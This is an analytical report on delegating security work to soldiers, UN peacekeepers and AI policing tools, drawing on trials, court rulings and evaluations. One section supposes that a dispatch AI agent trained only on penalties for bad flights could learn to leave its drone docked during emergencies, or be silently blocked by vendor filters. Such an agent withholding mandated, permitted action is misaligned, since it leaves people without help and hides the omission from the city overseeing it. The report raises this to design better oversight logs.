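The official records and the monitors' notes contain almost no abuse, so the finding depends on the surveys. The soldiers also knew that monitors were watching them, which may have improved their behaviour. Still, it is plausible that the patrols gave police officers more opportunities to mistreat people, because Colombian soldiers can detain suspects but only the police can arrest them. An evaluation of the soldiers alone would not have detected any abuse by the police.

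### Residents who wanted more soldiers

*Mano dura* ("iron fist"), a companion study by Blair, Mendoza-Mora and Weintraub published in 2025, found that the patrols made residents more supportive of military policing. After the second survey, the researchers gave people a hotline number to call or text if they wanted more army patrols. Patrolled blocks averaged 0.053 more requests than control blocks, which averaged 0.028, so demand nearly tripled. But that was only about 11 extra requests across all 214 patrolled blocks.

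The survey also asked whether a military coup would be justified when there is a lot of crime. Agreement was 4.8 percentage points higher on both patrolled and adjacent blocks, where about half of residents agreed. Residents of patrolled blocks were also more likely to agree that it is sometimes good to forget the law and deal with a crime immediately. However, they were no more likely to approve of neighbours beating a thief or to vote for right-wing candidates in that October's city elections. The main tables report only the usual statistical test, so these results need some of the same caution as the increase in crime.

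Oddly, people wanted more of the programme even though it hadn't reduced crime. Residents didn't feel safer either, although some evidence suggests that business owners did. The researchers also interviewed 49 local civil society leaders, and only two opposed army patrols. Many compared soldiers favourably with the police, and one said, "I live in fear of the police." If residents blamed the police for the extra abuse, the patrols may have increased demand for soldiers partly by making the police worse.

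Public approval is therefore a poor test of whether a delegation works. A mayor who judged Plan Fortaleza by its hotline would have extended a programme with no measured effect on crime. The patrols also changed the opinions that a later poll would have measured. Approval may also mostly reflect dislike of the police. In a 2014 survey of 25 countries in the Americas, people trusted the army more than the police in all but one.

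Approval still matters because a city shouldn't impose armed patrols or camera drones on people who reject them, so a council vote remains a sensible condition for starting. Reassurance can also have value in itself, for instance if shopkeepers stay open later. But a council that wants to know what residents think of drones should ask whether they would rather spend the same money on more officers or street lighting, and should measure crime and injuries separately.

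### Mexico and the problem of where soldiers are sent

Cali's patrols lasted seven weeks, while Mexico has used soldiers against drug cartels on a large scale since December 2006. The political scientists Gustavo Flores-Macías and Jessica Zarkin found that complaints of human rights violations increased during the Mexican deployments, according to The World (2023). In another study, they found that people in areas with repeated clashes between soldiers and traffickers tended to think better of the army and of military policing. This result, after more than a decade of deployments in Mexico, is close to the one in Cali. Other researchers, including Valeria Espinosa and Donald Rubin, have found signs that the military interventions in Mexico increased violence.

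None of these studies could assign soldiers at random, and governments usually send soldiers where violence is already rising. Suppose a city has 40 murders in one year and would have had 70 the next, but has 60 because soldiers arrived. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute 20 extra murders to the soldiers, when they prevented 10. The comparison can also overstate the soldiers' benefit, because if they arrive in an unusually violent year, violence may well fall afterwards without their help.

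Researchers often compare places that received soldiers with similar places that didn't, but they can't be sure that the places were alike in everything that mattered. In Cali, a lottery decided where soldiers patrolled, which avoids this problem. The patrols there were light and lasted only a short time, a weakness that the Mexican evidence partly makes up for. Neither kind of study has found the large benefits that governments promise, and their agreement is more persuasive than either result alone.

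### The case for sending soldiers

Defenders of military policing point out that police in much of Latin America are badly paid and equipped, and that some work with the gangs. Soldiers usually have better training, transport and weapons, and often face stricter discipline. Military policing is also popular. In a 2012 survey of 19 Latin American countries, 78% of respondents agreed that soldiers should help fight crime.

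Defenders can also point to the limits of the trial in Cali. The city's gangs were small and fragmented, so the trial didn't test what happens where a cartel controls whole districts and the police can't enter. Soldiers also patrolled some blocks in every neighbourhood. If their presence discouraged crime across a whole district, the control blocks would have benefited too, and the comparison would not have shown the effect.

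These are good reasons not to rule out that soldiers can help, but weaker reasons to send them, because nobody has yet measured the claimed benefits. Soldiers also aren't trained to investigate crimes, and a patrol that moves on after 11 minutes leaves that work to the same police force as before. The defenders' case is strongest for a short emergency when the police have lost control, provided the government uses the time to repair the police.

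### The Posse Comitatus Act and the National Guard

Courts can restrict military policing without deciding whether it reduces crime. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act. State governors normally command the National Guard, a reserve force, and the ban applies to its members only once the president takes them into federal service.

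In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump took control of 4,000 members of the California National Guard over the governor's objections. He relied on a little-used law that allows this when there is a rebellion or when the president can't enforce federal law with "the regular forces". Judge Charles Breyer ordered him to return control to the state. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the deployment continue and said courts owed the president great deference. In September, Breyer ruled that the troops had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by doing police work such as crowd control, but the appeals court put that ruling on hold too.

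On 23 December 2025, in a case from Illinois, the Supreme Court said that "regular forces" in the law on the National Guard probably means the military. This reading connects that law to the Posse Comitatus Act. Under this reading, to call up the Guard, the president must first have legal authority to use the army for law enforcement and then show that the army isn't enough, a standard few protests would meet.

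The Ninth Circuit applied this reading on 23 October 2026 and ruled 2–1 that the Los Angeles deployment had been unlawful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The majority accepted that violence had occurred but found no organised uprising, according to the conservative site RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026). The government had tried to drop its appeal before the decision, but the majority refused to allow it, partly because it didn't want a losing party to escape a binding precedent that way. The dissenting judge thought the court should have allowed the withdrawal, according to Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*.

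The ruling binds later panels of the same court, but a Guard deployment in Washington continues under a different law, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful*. The ruling came 16 months after the California deployment began, although courts had already ordered the troops out of Los Angeles in December 2025, six months into the deployment. A rule that requires approval before deployment, such as California's for military equipment, doesn't depend on a court acting quickly.

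The Posse Comitatus Act would also do little to control AI in policing. It restricts who enforces the law, not what equipment they use, so a police force could buy an AI agent designed for the battlefield without violating the Act.

### What carries over to AI agents

A camera drone, like an army patrol, may deter people only while they can see it, and crime may rise once it has gone. A city that tries out drones should keep counting crimes for some months after the flights stop, including on neighbouring streets. Blair and Weintraub found no clear sign that the army patrols pushed crime onto adjacent blocks, but they could check this only because they had set those blocks apart in advance. A city could assign drone patrols by lot, as they did with army patrols.

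The results on police abuse may be the most useful for AI. An agent can follow its mandate perfectly and still lead to more harm by sending officers into more confrontations. Evaluations of the agent should therefore include complaints against those officers.

Temporary powers can also be extended. In 2019 Mexico amended its constitution to let the president use the armed forces for public security for five more years, and in 2022 it extended the period to nine. Software may be even harder to give up, because no troops are waiting to go home and the supplier earns money from each renewal. If residents like the drones, as they liked the patrols in Cali, councillors will find it hard to let the programme expire. Deciding before the launch what result would justify renewal could make this easier.

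Other parts of the comparison fail. Critics fear that soldiers trained to overwhelm an enemy will treat civilians the same way, but an AI agent has no such habit unless its developers train it for combat. An army is also a political force with its own officers, budget and, in much of Latin America, a history of taking power. Software has no officer corps that could seize the government for itself, so the danger comes from whoever controls it, particularly if it replaces people who might refuse an unlawful order.

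The soldiers' popularity may not carry over to AI agents either. People in Cali liked the soldiers partly because they weren't the police. People may view a drone with a police badge the way they view the police.

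## How multinational missions have been judged

Multinational missions are harder to judge than the soldiers' visits in Cali. Researchers there could randomly choose which blocks soldiers visited, but nobody assigns peacekeepers to wars at random. Evaluators have looked at both whether a mission carries out its tasks (process performance) and what those tasks achieve (outcome performance).

Whether a mission attempts its mandated tasks (process) and what results (outcomes) can diverge. In Cambodia, UN peacekeepers gave up disarming the factions, a central part of their mandate, but about 90% of registered voters turned out for the election they organised in 1993. At Tongping in South Sudan, peacekeepers tried to carry out their mandate and civilians still died. Blair and colleagues leave open how closely process and outcomes are related, but argue that anyone who wants to learn from a mission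 should assess process first, because nobody can tell whether a task works without knowing whether the mission attempted it.

The same mission can have different results in different places. *South Sudan Case Study* (2020), published by the International Peace Institute, a New York think tank, credits the mission there with saving thousands of lives by sheltering people in its compounds. It also describes blatant failures to protect people beside the mission's bases in Malakal in February 2016 and in Juba that July, with strikingly similar mistakes both times.

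### 507 attacks on civilians

In 2014 the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services published the best-known study of process performance, *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates*, which covered eight missions and drew on 170 interviews. It also identified 507 incidents involving attacks on civilians in the Secretary-General's reports for 2010 to 2013. Missions reported an immediate response, meaning political or military action during the attack, in 101 of these incidents (20%).

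The rate was 68% in Abyei, a small disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan, 26% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and below 10% in Haiti and South Sudan. The ten deadliest attacks killed more than 2,000 people in total, and no mission reported responding during any of them. Afterwards, missions sent patrols, flew out the wounded and opened investigations.

Peacekeepers were usually absent when an attack happened, and even when present they almost never used force to protect civilians. Only four missions said they had ever fired a warning shot, and only three had ever fired to kill. Shows of force were also rare. In one exception, about 8,000 armed youths approached the South Sudanese town of Pibor in December 2011 after destroying a neighbouring town, and the mission positioned armoured vehicles alongside the national army to turn them back.

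The 20% figure measures what missions do once prevention has failed. It does not count patrols that scared off armed groups, because the list contains only attacks that happened. It may also miss responses that never reached the Secretary-General's reports, and the missions had very different areas to cover. These limitations do not easily explain the missions' record in the ten deadliest attacks.

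### Two chains of command

These missions already had permission to use force, since the Security Council had authorised it in every one of their mandates. The evaluators found several reasons why they didn't, and the most important for anyone designing a delegation is a double chain of command. On paper, a battalion in a UN mission takes orders from the mission's force commander. The interviews suggested that an order to use force often went like this:

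1. The force commander orders a battalion to act.
2. The battalion's commander reports the order to his own capital and asks for advice.
3. The capital objects, perhaps because it has imposed "national caveats", which are written or unwritten limits on what its troops may do.
4. The battalion's commander follows the capital, even against the force commander's order.
5. The mission doesn't report the refusal to UN headquarters, so nobody there takes it up with the government concerned.

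Several commanders confirmed that they consulted their governments. The evaluators knew of no case in which a mission had told the Security Council about a refused order, or even mentioned one in its routine reports to headquarters. Mission officers reportedly preferred "harmonious relations" with the contingents.

Governments that send troops have a reasonable case for keeping some control over them. They have to explain any deaths to their own public, and several told the evaluators that the risks had grown beyond what they were willing to accept. A government that couldn't limit how its soldiers were used might not send any. But an undeclared caveat is much worse than a declared one, because the force commander will make plans that rely on troops who won't move.

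Individual peacekeepers had their own reasons to hold back. In a confidential UN survey in 2013, they said they feared being court-martialed, sent home, losing money or even being prosecuted by the International Criminal Court if someone judged their use of force excessive. One interviewee said, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction." Doing nothing was therefore safest for a soldier, regardless of the mandate.

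Missions also considered themselves too weak to fight, and some used legal arguments to justify staying out. When the M23 rebels took the Congolese city of Goma in November 2012, UN leaders argued that peacekeepers could only support the national army, which had fled. But the mandate also allowed peacekeepers to protect civilians on their own. Training and guidance didn't help much with ambiguous cases, such as armed men who extort money from villagers by frightening them, without using violence.

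The evaluators thought clearer wording could change this. In 2013 the Council gave a new brigade in Congo the task of "targeted offensive operations", where other mandates had authorized only "all necessary means", and M23 surrendered later that year. The evaluators took this to suggest that a clear mandate matters more than anything else for a mission's willingness to use force. That goes too far, because the brigade also brought about 3,000 fresh troops whose governments were willing to let them fight. M23 took up arms again in 2021 and recaptured Goma in January 2025.

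### Objections and a second inspection

The UN's peacekeeping department accepted the evaluators' recommendations but disputed much of their reasoning. It argued that force is a last resort and should be rare, and that the evaluators had defined it so narrowly that escorting civilians to safety didn't count. It also thought the evaluators had neglected host governments, which have the main duty to protect their people and sometimes block a mission's movements. It called problems with command "exceedingly rare".

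The point about force has some merit, since the evaluators themselves described the deterrent value of peacekeepers' presence as enormous, though impossible to quantify. The claim about command is much less convincing, because the department cannot know how rare refused orders are if missions don't report them.

The recommendation on refused orders also became weaker. The draft recommended that headquarters regularly report the outcome of such cases to the Security Council. The department questioned whether the Council was the right place to raise them. In the final version, the Secretary-General "may consider" informing the Council if a problem is systemic or material. The Council, as the principal, still had no guarantee of being told that its delegate had refused an order.

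A follow-up, the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Inspection of the performance of missions’ operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018), covered four of the five largest missions with protection mandates between March 2014 and July 2017. According to the International Peace Institute (2020), missions reported responding to 62% of incidents, but 64% of those responses came after the incident and only 12% before it. If the remaining 24% came during the incident, missions responded in time to interrupt about 15% of all incidents. The two studies covered different missions and periods, so this doesn't show a decline from 20%, but it doesn't suggest progress either.

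The inspectors also found that whether a mission responded to an incident was related to whether it knew in advance where the threat was, but had little or no relationship to the mission's capability or distance from the incident. This counts against the usual explanation that missions fail to respond mainly because they lack resources, but doesn't refute it, because better-equipped missions may have faced harder incidents.

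The inspection led to nine recommendations. The website of the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services lists none of them as carried out, although the entry may be out of date. Di Razza (2020), in *The Accountability System for the Protection of Civilians in UN Peacekeeping*, found that the UN was weakest at monitoring performance and attaching consequences to it. The UN tended to let missions evaluate themselves, and to check whether they had followed procedures rather than what they had achieved. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Managing Peace Operations* (2025) still listed the lack of meaningful accountability for military and police performance among the UN's persistent problems.

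### Larger missions and fewer deaths

Studies of outcomes are far more favourable to peacekeepers. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, combined monthly figures on UN personnel and civilian deaths in African civil wars from 1991 to 2008. Shannon writes in a guest post that the study covered 36 conflicts, 12 of which had UN missions. The researchers counted troops, police and unarmed observers separately because earlier work had often treated a force of 30,000 and a handful of observers as the same.

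Fewer civilians died in conflicts with more UN troops and police. In a statistical model, expected civilian deaths fell from about 106 a month with no UN troops to fewer than two with 8,000. Larger numbers of UN observers were not linked to fewer deaths, which makes sense if deterring armed groups requires armed personnel.

As with the soldiers in Mexico, the effect of UN missions is hard to measure because the UN chooses where to send them. If it picks the deadliest wars, a simple comparison will understate the benefit. But the UN often waits for a ceasefire before it sends many troops, and deaths would then have fallen without them, so a comparison can also overstate the benefit.

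Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- Hultman and colleagues followed changes in the size of each mission month by month and controlled for other features of the conflict. This helps with lasting differences between wars, but less with a ceasefire that arrives at the same time as the troops.
- Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep the Peace?*, first worked out where peacekeepers tend to go after civil wars. She then controlled for conditions that affect both their arrival and the chance of renewed fighting, and still found that they made peace more stable.
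- Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) matched conflicts that had UN missions with similar ones that didn't. Missions sent after a war helped peace last, but those sent during a war didn't clearly shorten it.
- Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek (2020), in *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, used the rotation of African states through temporary seats on the Security Council. Members steer peacekeepers towards places they care about, and the timing of their turn has little to do with how a particular war is going. The extra peacekeepers did protect civilians.

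The last method comes closest to random assignment, but a state with a Council seat might also send mediators or aid to the same places, and the estimate of the peacekeepers' effect would then include the effects of that help.

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the whole body of research and found that peacekeeping was consistently associated with less violence, despite well-known weaknesses in the studies. They wanted researchers to move on from whether peacekeeping works to when and how it does. Not everyone considers the question of whether it works settled. Matthew Kocher published a critical re-analysis of the 2013 study in 2014, and the original researchers replied the following year. Only 12 conflicts had missions, so the results can depend heavily on a few extreme cases, such as the genocide in Rwanda, which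 killed at least half a million people while the UN cut its small force there to a few hundred.

A mission's size isn't enough either. A commentary from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum tests the 2013 study against Srebrenica, where the UN mission was part of a very large deployment in Bosnia. Its mandate allowed troops to use force, but only "in self-defense", which left a lot of doubt about whom they were supposed to defend.

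The favourable death figures and the 20% response rate can both be right. Peacekeepers may prevent many attacks by being nearby and still do very little about the attacks that happen. That would also explain why people keep fleeing to UN bases. This deterrence is fragile, though, because it depends on armed groups believing that the peacekeepers might fight, and a group has less reason to believe that after watching them stand aside a few times.

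### Police-led missions in the Solomon Islands and Haiti

Most UN missions operate in civil wars, so they are only loosely comparable to police work. The Solomon Islands and Haiti both received missions centred on policing, with very different results.

From 1998, militias from the islands of Guadalcanal and Malaita fought each other in the Solomon Islands. About 200 people died, and part of the police force sided with one of the militias. In 2003 the prime minister asked Australia for help. The Solomon Islands parliament passed a law giving a regional mission wide powers, including the power of arrest, and about 2,200 people from Pacific countries arrived that July. Police led the security work, and soldiers protected them. The most feared militia leader surrendered within weeks, and the mission eventually collected about 3,700 weapons. Foreign officials also worked inside the treasury,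 courts and prisons.

The fighting never resumed, so the mission did well on the outcome that mattered most. But it was slow and expensive. The soldiers left in 2013 and the police in June 2017, 14 years after they arrived. Jenny Hayward-Jones (2014), in *Australia's Costly Investment in Solomon Islands*, put Australia's spending in the first decade at A$2.6 billion, which is about A$5,000 for each resident of Solomon Islands. The mission also left some problems unsolved. Rioters burned much of the capital's Chinatown in April 2006, when the mission's police were badly prepared. Another riot damaged the same area in 2021, and the government had to ask for Australian police and soldiers again.

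Haiti has had far less help for its size.

| | Solomon Islands, 2003 | Haiti, Kenyan-led mission, 2025 | Haiti, Gang Suppression Force, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | About 2,200 | About 1,000 | 2,285 |
| Planned size or ceiling | About 2,200 | 2,500 | 5,500, plus 50 civilians |
| Residents for each member | About 200 | About 12,000 | About 5,000 |
| Consent | Elected government and parliament | Unelected government | Unelected government |
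| Money | Mostly Australia | Mostly voluntary contributions | Voluntary contributions, plus a UN-funded support office |

The Security Council authorised the Kenyan-led mission to Haiti in October 2023, and its first officers landed in June 2024. It never reached half its planned size and had no helicopters of its own. Gangs spread beyond the capital. The UN counted more than 5,600 killings in 2024, about 1,000 more than the year before, but the mission arrived halfway through that year. Its record is weak evidence of whether foreign police can suppress gangs, because the states that voted for the mission didn't give it enough people or money for a proper test.

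The Solomon Islands was an easier case as well as a better-funded one. The worst fighting was over by 2003, the militias were small, and one country paid for and led almost everything, so the mission had few competing governments to satisfy. The wording of its mandate mattered least, so a planner would gain little by copying it for Haiti.

### The Gang Suppression Force so far

The Gang Suppression Force, which replaced the Kenyan-led mission, is also well short of its ceiling. Diario Libre's *Despliegue anunciado por Bukele se acerca al total de la fuerza antipandillas* (2026) describes an internal table that lists 2,285 people in the force in October 2026, about 42% of the ceiling for soldiers and police. Sri Lanka and Chad supplied 70% of them. The total is still a large increase from the roughly 1,500 in Haiti when the Council renewed the mandate in September for six months, to 31 March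 2027.

China, Russia and Pakistan abstained on that vote, as they had a year earlier, and Infobae reports their reasons. China objected to making an outside force the main answer to a crisis that also comes from bad governance, poverty and ties between some police officers and gangs. Russia repeated its doubts about the force's structure and funding, and wanted other countries to stop the flow of weapons and money to the gangs. Pakistan asked for a broader response led by Haitians, though it hoped the force would reach full strength. The United States replied that the force was beginning to work, opening roads and entering areas where the Haitian police couldn't go.

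The benchmarks the Council had required appeared in June 2026, only three months before the renewal vote. Most of the public evidence since the vote comes from the forces themselves, as *Haiti Gang Raids Widen Beyond Martissant* (The Rio Times, 2026) points out. On 19 November the force announced a "new phase" of operations. Haitian police said they killed at least 54 suspected gang members in one district that day and the next, without losing an officer. *La speranza di una tappa del Papa ad Haiti* (In Terris, 2026) quotes a human rights activist who put the deaths between 19 and 22 November at more than 100, and nobody has published an independent count.

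The force's own operations have been smaller. It said it killed at least six suspected gang members at a bridge on the edge of the capital, according to Africanews' *Haiti gang suppression force says it has killed multiple gang members* (2026). According to Diario Libre's *Un miembro de la fuerza multinacional herido y un pandillero muerto* (2026), the force killed one person and detained 40 in a raid north of the airport on 2 December, and one of its members was wounded. It also handed a child to Haitian child protection authorities.

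Counting dead gang members is a bad way to measure success in Haiti, where the UN estimates that 30 to 50% of gang members are children. The Rio Times' *Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026* (2026) reports that at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 died fighting security forces in August after a gang had forced them to join.

Other outcome figures are mixed. The UN office in Haiti counted 1,167 killings from July to September 2026, down from an average of about 1,525 in the two previous quarters, but kidnappings for ransom rose to 137 from 81 the quarter before. Total killings are also an ambiguous measure because they include people killed by the security forces. Gangs caused just over 45% of the deaths and injuries that quarter, and vigilantes about 5%. Most of the rest presumably came from security operations, so a more aggressive force could raise the total while making some districts safer.

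A raid near the northern town of Gros-Morne on 28 September shows that a force can complete its task and still leave people worse off. After the operation, gang members attacked civilians nearby. Amnesty International counted at least 11 dead, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Force Says It Cleared Church of Gangs* (2026), and the interim mayor 14, apparently including three suspected gang members. In November the force said it had cleared a church and a school north of the town, but did not say how long it would stay to protect them.

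The double chain of command may be returning in a new form. El Salvador had 225 soldiers in the force in October and sent more than 2,000 others. The UN says most of those are outside the force. Diario Libre noted at the end of that month that nobody had clarified who would command the new troops or how long they would stay. Salvadoran soldiers could therefore be working near each other under different commanders and different rules on detention and complaints.

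### Testing an agent for inaction

The UN evaluators in 2014 found the missions' inaction by starting from a list of attacks instead of a list of operations. An inspector who looked only for abuses would have given most of the peacekeepers good marks. An inspection of an AI agent could miss inaction in the same way. Suppose the imaginary city's dispatch agent receives 1,000 calls in a year that qualify for a drone and launches on 200 of them, always within its limits. A report based on flight logs would show 200 flights and no breaches. The 800 missed calls would appear only if somebody compared the logs with the dispatchers' records.

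Software can acquire incentives similar to the peacekeepers' even if it feels no fear. If a developer penalises an agent in training for every bad flight but never for a missed emergency, the agent may learn to leave the drone on its dock. The duty commander who approves its requests may be just as cautious if the city investigates approvals but never refusals.

An agent can also have two chains of command, because the city gives it a mandate but the vendor controls its settings and filters. If a vendor's filter blocks a launch that the city has authorised, and the log records only "no launch", the city is in the position of a force commander facing an undeclared national caveat. The log should therefore record each qualifying call on which the agent did nothing, the reason, and who set the limit that stopped it.

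The city's mandate also needs a small change. It says what the agent "may do alone", so an agent that never launches a drone breaks no rule. The UN evaluators read the Council's authorisation as a duty to act within a mission's means, but many missions evidently did not read it that way. The city could make the duty explicit by requiring the agent to launch a drone for every stabbing or drowning when a drone is free and the weather is safe.

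This duty shouldn't extend to every power. Peacekeepers watching a massacre usually made a worse mistake by doing nothing than by acting, but an agent deciding whether to follow a man down the street is often right to do nothing. A target for how often it follows people would encourage needless intrusion. The city should set separate limits for missed emergencies and unjustified actions and report both figures, because a combined score would let an agent make up for filming gardens without justification by reaching more fires.

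## Testing AI systems in police work before and after deployment

A city that wants to limit both missed emergencies and unjustified actions by its AI agent needs a trial to measure how often each occurs. The trial should also establish whether the agent makes the public safer, whom its errors affect, and how well officers would have done the same work. Police forces have published a good deal about whether their systems do the task, but much less about these other questions.

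### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people, and the software finds all 10. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people, it raises about 100 false alerts. About 91% of the roughly 110 alerts officers receive are then wrong, even though the software was right about 99.9% of the people it scanned.

The share of alerts that are wrong depends on how many people in the crowd are wanted as much as on the software. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, the same software would produce 1,000 correct alerts and 99 wrong ones, so only 9% would be wrong. To work out how often officers will stop the wrong person, a police chief therefore needs both the vendor's accuracy figure and an estimate of how many wanted people are likely to walk past.

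### Live facial recognition in Britain

The Metropolitan Police's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists the number of faces, alerts and arrests for each deployment of live facial recognition (LFR) in London. The table sums the figures for 248 deployments up to 7 September. The Croydon figures are from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and the last two rows are from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

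| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Known false alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, January to early September 2026 | About 4.1 million | About 2,400 | 13 | About 1,270 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | Not reported | 1 | 173 |
| London railway stations, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Western Australia | Over 900,000 | 209 | Not reported | 79 in three months |

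The first row probably includes some of the Croydon scans. London's false alert rate was about one in 313,000 faces, and about one alert in 190 was wrong. This is much more accurate than the earlier London trials, in which most of the matches that officers checked were wrong. The log also lists nearly 40 alerts as correct but "unconfirmed", perhaps because officers lost the person in the crowd. Even if all of those were wrong, about 98% of alerts would be right.

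The railway trial produced only one alert, which was wrong, but its false alert rate was at least as good as London's. At London's alert rate, the trial's 500,000 faces would have produced about 300 alerts. Both forces use NEC software, so the difference probably comes from the watchlists. London's had about 18,000 names, while British Transport Police were looking for people wanted for serious offences. Their trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, according to figures obtained by journalists at Liberty Investigates.

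None of these figures includes wanted people who walked past unrecognised. To measure how many the software misses, testers have to send people they know are on the watchlist past the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory did this with volunteers for a 2023 study that the London and South Wales forces commissioned. The software recognised about 89% of the volunteers at a slightly looser setting than London uses now.

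Even arrests from live facial recognition (LFR) are hard to count. For 2025, South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives 1,010 and Biometric Update more than 1,100. But City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* reports that submissions to the High Court gave a figure of 801 "specifically as a result of LFR". The larger totals may include people whom officers arrested for other reasons during a deployment.

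Only about half of correct alerts led to an arrest in 2026. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes a man whom officers stopped and questioned after an alert about court-imposed restrictions, then let go. Such a stop may be a useful check on a dangerous offender or a nuisance for someone complying with the restrictions, so a trial should record what each stop achieved.

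The published figures don't show what the same officers would have achieved with the cameras off. A force could find out by choosing at random which days to switch them on. It could also put a random half of the people wanted for minor offences on the watchlist and compare how quickly it finds people in each half.

The evidence on public safety is weaker still. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in Croydon was 10.5% lower during the pilot than a year earlier. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* reports that the force had already claimed a 12% fall after only 13 deployments, before its planned evaluation. Such before-and-after comparisons are as unreliable here as they were for soldiers in Mexico, particularly because police chose Croydon partly for its high crime. If, for example, crime in similar town centres fell by 8% over the same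 months, the cameras could explain only about 2.5 percentage points of the drop.

### Eight of ten false alerts

In the year to September 2025, London's live facial recognition system produced 10 false alerts from more than three million faces. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that none of them led to an arrest. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant.

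Whether the force's claim is right depends on the racial mix of the people scanned. If half were black, chance alone would produce eight or more black people among ten false alerts about 5% of the time. If 30% were black, that would happen less than 0.2% of the time. About 13.5% of Londoners are black. The share was probably higher where police deployed the cameras, but the public log doesn't record it, so outsiders can't check the claim.

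A facial recognition watchlist can cause racial disparities in false alerts even if the software treats everyone alike. A stranger is most likely to set off a false alert if he resembles someone on the list, so a list with a disproportionate number of black people will produce more false alerts for black passers-by. They are harmed by these errors whether the watchlist or the software is the cause. The British government plans to require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, but a laboratory test of the software alone would miss the effect of the watchlist.

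### AI-written reports, gunshots and drones

Randomised trials of police AI are rare. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Ian Adams and colleagues tested whether AI assistance speeds up report writing, in a trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports. The assistance made no significant difference to writing time. A separate analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year had the same result. Axon, which sells such software, had publicised a time saving of 82% at one Colorado department.

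The trial measured speed, so it does not show whether AI-written reports are more or less accurate, which matters far more to a defendant. According to The Spokesman-Review, California and Utah now require disclosure when officers use AI to write a report. That should make it easier to compare how reports written with and without AI hold up in court.

Gunshot detection systems use microphones across a district to alert police to suspected shots. The best known is ShotSpotter. A consultancy that the company hired put the system's accuracy at 97%, but Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them.

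The consultancy relied on police customers to report errors, but officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether anyone fired a gun there. The inspector general's figure errs in the other direction, because someone can fire a gun and leave no trace. Neither figure measures whether the sensors make people safer. In *Gunshot Detection Technology Effect on Gun Violence in Kansas City, Missouri* (2024), a study funded by the US Justice Department's research arm, Eric Piza and colleagues compared the area of Kansas City that had sensors with a weighted combination of similar areas. Police collected more ballistic evidence where there were sensors, but the researchers found no reduction in the number of people shot.

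For drones, the best model comes from medicine. Sofia Schierbeck and colleagues (2023), with money from a Swedish heart charity, studied drones that carry defibrillators to suspected cardiac arrests, and recorded what happened at every step:

- There were 211 suspected cardiac arrests in the area, and a drone flew to 72 of them.
- It delivered the defibrillator in 58 cases.
- In 55 cases the researchers knew when both the drone and the ambulance arrived, and the drone was first in 37, by a median of just over three minutes.
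- Of those 37 patients, 18 really had a cardiac arrest.
- Bystanders attached the defibrillator to six of the 18, two received a shock from it, and one of those two was alive 30 days later.

Saving one life may well justify the programme, but reporting only arrival times would have given a very different impression of how often the drones helped. The Fort Worth police figures cover little beyond arrival times. A police force could also record whether anyone got help sooner or officers used less force. It would need to compare those results with similar calls where no drone was sent.

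### Evaluations of agents

All these systems are narrow. A face matcher or a gunshot sensor doesn't choose its own next step, so a good test result for one provides little evidence about an agent that does. No police force appears to have published a trial of an agent that plans and acts over several steps.

Laboratory tests can at least suggest what to measure. In *τ-bench* (2024), Shunyu Yao and colleagues had AI agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy, and repeated each task several times. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. Newer models do much better, but repeating each task is still useful. A single test would probably miss the problem with an agent that handles the same stabbing correctly in only seven of eight runs.

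### Miami-Dade's autonomous patrol vehicle

The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida unveiled a self-driving patrol vehicle in October 2025. It has cameras all round, thermal imaging, a number-plate reader and a drone. In *When the patrol car drives itself*, police captain Cardona describes a 12-month pilot to evaluate response times, crime deterrence, officer safety and community trust. But in January 2026 the vehicle was not yet active in the field and the pilot had no end date, according to WLRN's *Nation’s first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* (2026).

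Those four measures are sensible, but the pilot is badly suited to them. *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* (Cetoute, 2025) reports plans for a deputy to ride in the vehicle for at least the first year while it follows preset routes. The vehicle therefore doesn't free a deputy for other work, and any deterrent effect may come from the presence of a police car rather than from its autonomy. Attacks on deputies are too rare for one vehicle to show a change in officer safety. The vehicle's first outings were planned for community events, where people are probably friendlier to the police than average.

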